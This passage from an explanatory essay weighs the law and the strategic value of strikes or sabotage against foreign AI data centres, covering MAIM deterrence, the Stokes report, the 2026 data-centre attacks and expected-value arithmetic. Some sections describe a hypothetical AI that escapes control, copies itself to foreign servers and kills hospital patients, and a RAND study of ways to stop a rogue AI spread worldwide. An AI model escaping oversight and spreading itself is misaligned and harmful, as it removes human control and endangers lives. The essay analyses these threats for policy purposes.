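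Consent could solve part of this problem, because members of MIRI's proposed treaty would agree in advance to strikes on their own hardware. The African Union offers a precedent, since its members have agreed that it may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute, however, whether a state can later withdraw such consent. MIRI's draft would also require the attacker to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, which would help others judge whether the strike was necessary. But a treaty cannot remove the Charter's protection from a country that never joined. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain don't provide a precedent for peacetime strikes either, because, according to Just Security, they took place during an existing armed conflict.

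Short of force, a state can still negotiate with the other government, and it can usually restrict chip exports and impose sanctions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty to cooperate against the threat from AI and that people could bring cases before international human-rights tribunals, as climate campaigners have done. Such cases would be more useful against European governments than against the United States or China, since neither of those two has accepted the jurisdiction of an international human-rights court.

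Sabotage is harder to classify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes hackers who quietly degrade a rival's training run. Corn and Jensen think that states could corrupt training data without using force. Such an operation could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced a rival such as China in matters it has a right to decide for itself. Corrupting data would probably not be a use of force if it only delayed a model, but it could be one if the faulty model later ran a hospital's equipment and patients died.

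### An uncontrolled AI runs on foreign servers

Suppose an AI system has copied itself to servers in a country fighting a civil war. From there it is disabling hospitals abroad, and hundreds of patients have died. The local government cannot reach the data centre. If the government invites another state to shut down the servers, that state may do so, by force if necessary and within the limits of the invitation. If the AI is only copying itself and has hurt nobody, there is no armed attack and other states have no right to bomb the servers.

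The difficult case is an AI that is killing people while the host government refuses help. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack. After the September 11 attacks, the Security Council recognized the right of self-defence in resolutions about terrorism. In 2014 the United States defended its strikes on Islamic State in Syria partly by arguing that Syria was unable or unwilling to stop the group. Several other governments have used this argument, but Brazil, Mexico and others have questioned it, and the International Court of Justice has not endorsed it.

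Applying self-defence to an escaped AI goes further than applying it to a terrorist group, whose members choose to attack. The AI may have no organization or human commander behind it. One argument is that self-defence depends on an attack's effects, so it should not matter whether a person or a machine caused the deaths. This is the most plausible way to bring an uncontrolled AI under Article 51, but it builds one disputed rule on another. A state relying on it would need to show that the AI was running on the targeted servers, that the host state had failed to stop it, and that destroying the servers would prevent further deaths.

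In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began to leak oil. The oil threatened Britain, though no one had attacked it. After other measures had failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later used the incident to illustrate the plea of necessity. But bombing a ship on the high seas differs from bombing a data centre on another state's territory. Most lawyers do not think that necessity can excuse armed force against another state.

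Necessity could more plausibly excuse a limited cyber operation that deleted the AI without damaging other systems. Before trying that, the threatened states could offer the host government engineers or ask telecommunications companies to cut the servers' connections. The Security Council could order those connections cut under its power to interrupt communications. If the host was neither a permanent member nor protected by one, the Council could also authorize force, which would avoid the dispute over whether a machine can commit an armed attack.

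## Whether military action would reduce the danger

Even a lawful strike on a foreign data centre could fail to make anyone safer. A government considering one needs to know what the strike would destroy, how quickly the other side could replace what it lost, and how likely the strike is to start a war. No state is publicly known to have attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI, so the evidence comes from strategic reasoning, crisis exercises, earlier strikes on nuclear programmes, and attacks on data centres during the 2026 war with Iran.

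### Deterrence by sabotage

Supporters of the best-known proposal hope that the threat of an attack would make the attack unnecessary. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They name three dangers: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI that escapes control. They want to keep advanced chips and models away from rogue actors. For rival states they describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which works in four steps:

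1. A state learns that a rival is close to building a superintelligence.
2. It fears both possible outcomes. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system could harm everyone.
3. The state therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It could begin with spies and covert cyberattacks, and go on to missile strikes on data centres or power plants.
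4. The rival expects this and doesn't attempt to race ahead in the first place.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters the leading AI powers from racing to build superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates their argument into three claims and two conclusions, which makes it easier to see where it might fail. For example, a government could fear a rival's superintelligence and still decide that sabotage was too dangerous.

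Governments' behaviour so far gives the forecast little support. American companies have said openly for years that they want to build superintelligence, and no government has publicly attacked their data centres to stop them. Chinese leaders may not believe that the companies are close, or they may think an attack would do them more harm than good. They may also have tried sabotage in secret. Only secret sabotage would mean that the mechanism is already at work.

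The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other during the Cold War even after a nuclear attack. In March 2025 three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued that the comparison is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, so it can keep the peace by doing nothing. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first over something its rival is building at home. If the rival ignores the warning, the state has to start the fighting or admit it was bluffing.

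### Visibility, thresholds and targets

The threat can deter only if each state can see what the other is doing. Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that companies can train models on clusters of more than 100,000 processors, and that a single training run could soon use up to a gigawatt of power. Satellites can photograph a site of that size and its power lines, but the images can't show whether the processors are training a superintelligence or running a shopping service. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation. Advanced AI needs computing power, electricity and skilled people, and dozens of sites around the world already have all three.

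A better training method would be harder still to detect. If a laboratory found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, it might need one modest building instead of a giant campus, and a foreign intelligence service would probably learn of the change only from a spy or an intercepted message. Supporters of MAIM reply that deterrence has never needed perfect knowledge. Thousands of people work on frontier AI, some of them talk, and a government planning a secret project can't be sure its rival won't find out. This is a fair answer for a large project that lasts several years, but it is less convincing if the decisive step takes a few weeks.

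Both governments also need to know which step would bring an attack. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. The United States could tell whether it had bombed the grid, but it would find it much harder to tell whether it had made "an aggressive bid for AI dominance", the behaviour that MAIM is supposed to deter. One possible threshold is AI research that runs with almost no human involvement. Laboratories are automating their research gradually, though, so a rival could object at 50 percent automation, at 90 percent, or not at all.

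If the threshold for a strike is vague, the state under threat may cross it without realizing, or the state that made the threat may strike over a harmless project. Agreed limits on the size of training runs, with mutual inspections, would be clearer, but two governments that could agree to these would have much less need to threaten each other.

The targets must also stay vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a government that expects an attack may instead put its processors underground, spread them over many sites, or place them beside hospitals and offices to discourage a strike. If the United States believed that China would finish moving its processors underground by the spring, it might decide to attack in the winter.

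Some readers also complained that the strategy presents an outcome its supporters want as inevitable. Governments read such documents, and if enough officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe that the other side will attack their data centres, each government may prepare to strike first. The forecast could then become more likely to come true.

### What Stokes recommended

In August 2026 a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, brought the idea of striking Chinese data centres to a wide audience. Stokes wrote the report, *Superpowers and AGI*, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

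None of the report's nine main recommendations calls for bombing. The closest is for the government to hold an exercise on when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China and a better way to track progress towards AGI. Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

In the body of the report, Stokes discusses strikes as something a "laggard state" could use against a rival that is ahead. He writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his description of missile and bomb attacks as the final option, which would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*,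 cites his blunter statement that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. At an online event after publication, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

Some coverage went further than Stokes had. TechRadar's headline is worded as an instruction to bomb. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an option for study as a proposal. Both TechRadar and Wilkins write that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although the report states that it makes no judgement on whether or when AGI will arrive.

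The headlines did have some basis, because a government that lists targets and works out what evidence would justify an attack has moved closer to attacking, even if it only means to be prepared. But the report also gives reasons for caution. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. He finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, and may never be. He also warns that it might emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable". If he is right on all three points, American leaders would probably have more time than a strike would imply, and no clear moment at which to order one.

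RAND has run an exercise like the one he wants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis game about a Chinese crash programme for AGI. A simulated national security adviser leads each meeting, and the participants discuss what the news means for the United States and how to respond. Such games are good at revealing what officials don't know and which agencies disagree, but they can't show whether a strike would work, because the organizers have to invent China's reaction.

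### The response in China and the United States

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times compared talk of such strikes to terrorism and stressed CNAS's close ties to the American government. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy in the White House, and the editors feared that extreme ideas could become official policy as staff move between think tanks and government. They described the report as evidence that American efforts to contain China's technology had slipped into "fantasies of force", and called for open international cooperation on AI.

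The editors wrote that the report raised the possibility of a "preemptive strike". An attack on a laboratory that might one day build AGI would be preventive, since no Chinese attack would be under way or imminent. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 more accurately called it preventive. The site condemned the idea as reckless but noted that a think-tank report is not a US government decision.

The same site reported criticism from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington. He warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and objected to attacking data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. His second objection applies even if the risk of war is small. A data centre that could train an AI weapon may be doing only civilian work, such as scheduling trains or screening patients for cancer, when it is attacked.

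### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres are easy to damage. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran attacked two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones on March 1, 2026. The drones caused fires and power cuts, and firefighting did further damage. A drone that hit near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently damaged it too. The Intercept (2026) calls these the first deliberate military attacks on private companies' data centres. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that owners protect such buildings against intruders but not against drones and missiles.

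According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, physical damage in the Gulf was moderate, but disruption was extensive and affected banking and consumer services. On March 11 another strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard.

Similar attacks would be unlikely to stop a country from developing AI. The Amazon sites provided cloud services, and customers notice within seconds when a payment system goes down, but a training run can be interrupted and resumed later. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they lose a building they can continue from the last copy on other machines. They may lose months finding enough processors, but they keep most of what they have learned.

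Some Chinese data centres would also be harder to reach than those in the Emirates, which lie across the Gulf from Iran, within easy range of cheap drones. China has put large data centres deep inland, in places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. American forces would have to get missiles or bombers past a nuclear power's air defences to reach them, and Chinese officers watching a missile approach could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Iran was also already at war with the United States and Israel when it launched its drones, so the attack is weak evidence of how a country at peace would react to a surprise strike.

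### What a strike would leave behind

A strike on a large training site would destroy processors, cooling equipment and transformers. If American export controls held and Chinese factories couldn't make enough chips, China might need a long time to replace them. But the attack would probably not destroy the following:

- **Saved copies of the model.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored in a common format, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.
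- **The researchers and their methods.** Most of them work in offices far from the machines, and killing them would raise much graver moral and legal objections.
- **Other laboratories.** China has several strong AI developers, and some would continue at sites the attackers had missed.
- **Projects in other countries.** If the danger is loss of control, an American company could still cause it.

A strike before training has produced anything dangerous could cause the longest delay, but the evidence of danger would be weakest at that point. Waiting might provide better evidence, but engineers could copy the model elsewhere in the meantime. There may be a short period when the evidence is good and the model still exists in only one place, but an intelligence service would have to recognize that period while it lasted.

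Attacks on nuclear programmes had similar limits, although nuclear material is much harder to copy than software. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded his nuclear work and made it secret. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack had helped turn a hesitant weapons programme into a determined one. The programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War and years of inspections. Analysts estimate that the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months.

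In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. An early intelligence assessment estimated that the attack had set Iran's programme back by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. They had several reasons, but the sequence fits a common pattern in which one strike creates pressure for another.

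### RAND on preventive attack and on rogue AI

In 2025, RAND published a study on whether a race for advanced AI could lead to a preventive attack, using strategic analysis based on scholarship on preventive war. Broadly, before attacking, leaders would have to believe that the rival's AI was about to shift power sharply against them, that an attack would stop it or delay it for long enough, and that they could bear the costs. The study treats such an attack as a real possibility, but uncertainty about AI makes it difficult for leaders to be confident of all three.

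American policy towards China in the 1960s shows that leaders can overestimate the danger of a rival's new weapon. Officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied whether to attack China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack at that time, and China tested its first nuclear weapon the next month. Some officials had expected terrible consequences, yet the two countries have not fought a nuclear war. One case can't prove that restraint is always right, and a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a few bombs.

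Another 2025 RAND study, by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, covers a different emergency, in which an AI system has escaped, spread to computers around the world and become a catastrophic threat. Vermeer assessed whether each of three technical options for fighting it could work and how much each would harm people.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear weapons explode high above the Earth and damage electronics below | Covering the world would take many explosions, and people would lose power, water and hospitals |
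| Global internet shutdown | Governments and companies cut the links between networks | Nobody controls the whole internet, and the AI might already be on the machines it needs |
| Specialized AI | Other programs hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power | The defenders could lose control of these programs too |

Vermeer found that none of the three options is adequate today. His study is a technical assessment of a hypothetical scenario, so it can't establish how a real rogue AI would behave. But it suggests that military force would be least useful once an AI system has spread widely. If the system is running in a single building, the operators can switch off the electricity. A missile strike becomes relevant only if the system is still confined to that building and the operators can't or won't cut the power.

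### A worked calculation

A simple calculation can show which beliefs matter most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster without a strike. A strike would have a 30 percent chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen, and a 20 percent chance of starting a war.

The strike lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three percentage points. Let D stand for the harm of the disaster and W for the harm of the war. The expected benefit of the strike is 0.03 × D, and its expected cost is 0.2 × W. The benefit exceeds the cost only if

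D / W > 0.2 / 0.03 ≈ 6.7

By this calculation, the strike is worthwhile only if the AI disaster would be at least about seven times as bad as the war. The calculation ignores the people the strike itself would kill, and it assumes that the war would not change the likelihood of an AI disaster. Armies at war might well rush untested AI systems into use, which would weaken the case for a strike.

The next table changes the inputs to fit different views. The numbers are again illustrative and don't come from the people who hold these views.

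| View | Chance of disaster without a strike | Chance that the strike prevents it | Chance of war | How many times as bad as the war the disaster must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 30% | 20% | 6.7 |
| Superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone | 95% | 30% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Losing the technological lead is itself the disaster | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.3 |
| AI will change society slowly, like earlier technologies | 0.1% | 30% | 20% | 667 |
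| Strikes rarely work and often escalate | 10% | 5% | 50% | 100 |
| Covert cyber sabotage is enough | 10% | 20% | 2% | 1 |

For people who agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a strike is worthwhile if the disaster would be at least 0.7 times as bad as the war, and extinction easily meets that condition. Their conclusion follows from their estimate of the danger, so an opponent has to dispute that estimate or doubt that the strike would work. People who expect slow change, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, would find almost no disaster bad enough to justify a strike and would favour better defences.

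In the row about technological leadership, which is the most revealing for the broad view, a high chance of losing the lead brings the required ratio down to 1.3. Even then, coming second in AI would have to be worse than a war between the United States and China to justify a strike. Few people would accept that it is unless they also expected the leader to use its AI to conquer or kill. The case for a strike would then rest on the threat to territory and lives, as the narrow view requires, and its supporters would need evidence of the rival's intentions.

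Sabotage looks much more attractive than missiles because it seems less likely to cause a war. This is why MAIM begins with cyberattacks, which Stokes thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But the result depends heavily on the 2 percent chance of war. If the chance were 10 percent, the disaster would have to be five times as bad as the war to justify sabotage. Corrupting a rival's model without destroying it might also make it behave unpredictably, which would increase the danger of losing control.

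The type of war matters as much as its probability. Suppose the AI disaster is extinction, which would kill eight billion people. If every war over a data centre became a nuclear war that killed five billion, extinction would be only 1.6 times as bad as the war, and the strike in the starting example would fail the test. If only one such war in twenty went that far and the others killed comparatively few people, the average death toll would be about 250 million. Extinction would then be about 32 times as bad, and the strike would pass. The five billion figure comes from a study of war between the United States and Russia, which each have far more warheads than China, so a nuclear war with China might kill fewer people. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many wars over data centres would turn nuclear.

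Given these results, a government should be wary of anyone who presents the calculation as proof. The three probabilities are guesses whose errors multiply, and the officials who propose a strike may also estimate its chance of success. A useful check is to ask them for the lowest chance of success at which they would still recommend the strike. In the starting example, that figure would be 20 percent if the disaster were ten times as bad as the war. An independent group could ask whether past strikes on hidden and replaceable targets have succeeded that often.

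### If the strike only delays the rival

The starting example assumes that a successful strike prevents the disaster for good. Suppose instead it has a 30 percent chance of delaying the disaster by two years, after which the rival rebuilds and the danger returns unchanged. If people would otherwise live for about forty more years on average, a two-year delay is worth a twentieth as much as full prevention. The expected benefit then falls from 0.03 × D to 0.0015 × D, and the disaster would have to be about 133 times as bad as the war for the strike to be worthwhile.

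A delay is worth more if the two governments use it to agree on limits, or if researchers use it to learn how to control the next generation of models. If there were a one in four chance that using the delay this way would remove the danger permanently, the strike would prevent the disaster with probability 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percent, and the required ratio would be about 27. But the bombing could make an agreement less likely, because Chinese leaders would have to negotiate with the government that had just attacked them.

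The strike could even increase the danger. After the attack on Osirak, Saddam Hussein worked harder on nuclear weapons, and in secret. A country that had lost a data centre might likewise rebuild underground, bring in its armed forces and skip safety tests. Suppose rushing raised the chance of disaster after rebuilding from 10 to 14 percent. Counting both the strikes that fail and those that lead to a lasting solution, the total chance of disaster would be 10.15 percent, slightly higher than if nobody had attacked. The strike would then be unjustified however much worse the disaster was than the war, because it would risk war without making disaster less likely.

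Repeated strikes add to the risk of war. If each attack carried a 20 percent chance of war, a government that had to attack every two years would face almost a 50 percent chance of war after three attacks. Yudkowsky argues that a clear threat backed by a large coalition could make even the first strike unnecessary. That would be much better than repeated bombing, but it depends on visible limits and an agreement, both of which MAIM lacks. Such a coalition might succeed against one small country that relies on imported chips. The United States and China would have to be members, since neither could expect to bomb the other repeatedly and avoid a war.

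### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, later worked with his colleague David Frelinger on a way to make attacks less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race is dangerous because each government expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their proposal, inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, is to make the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient.

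In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles on submarines, neither could hope to disarm the other with a surprise attack, and neither had to launch at the first warning. A country could apply this idea to AI by spreading out its data centres, keeping spare electrical transformers and storing copies of its models in several places. It could also strengthen its armed forces and power grid against AI-enabled attacks, so that a rival's sudden advance would be less frightening.

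This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. The better policy depends on what a rival could do with its AI. If a superintelligence would let one state disarm all the others, they would fear a well-protected data centre as much as a weapon they could not stop, and might attack before its owner finished the defences. If the advantage came slowly and other states could adapt, protecting data centres would give everyone less reason to strike and more time to think.

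Resilience would also be useful in ordinary emergencies, even if no rival ever came close to superintelligence. It would do little against an out-of-control superintelligence, so people who expect one soon are right to find it inadequate. But bombing one country's data centre would not protect anyone from that danger either if a company in another country was a few months behind.
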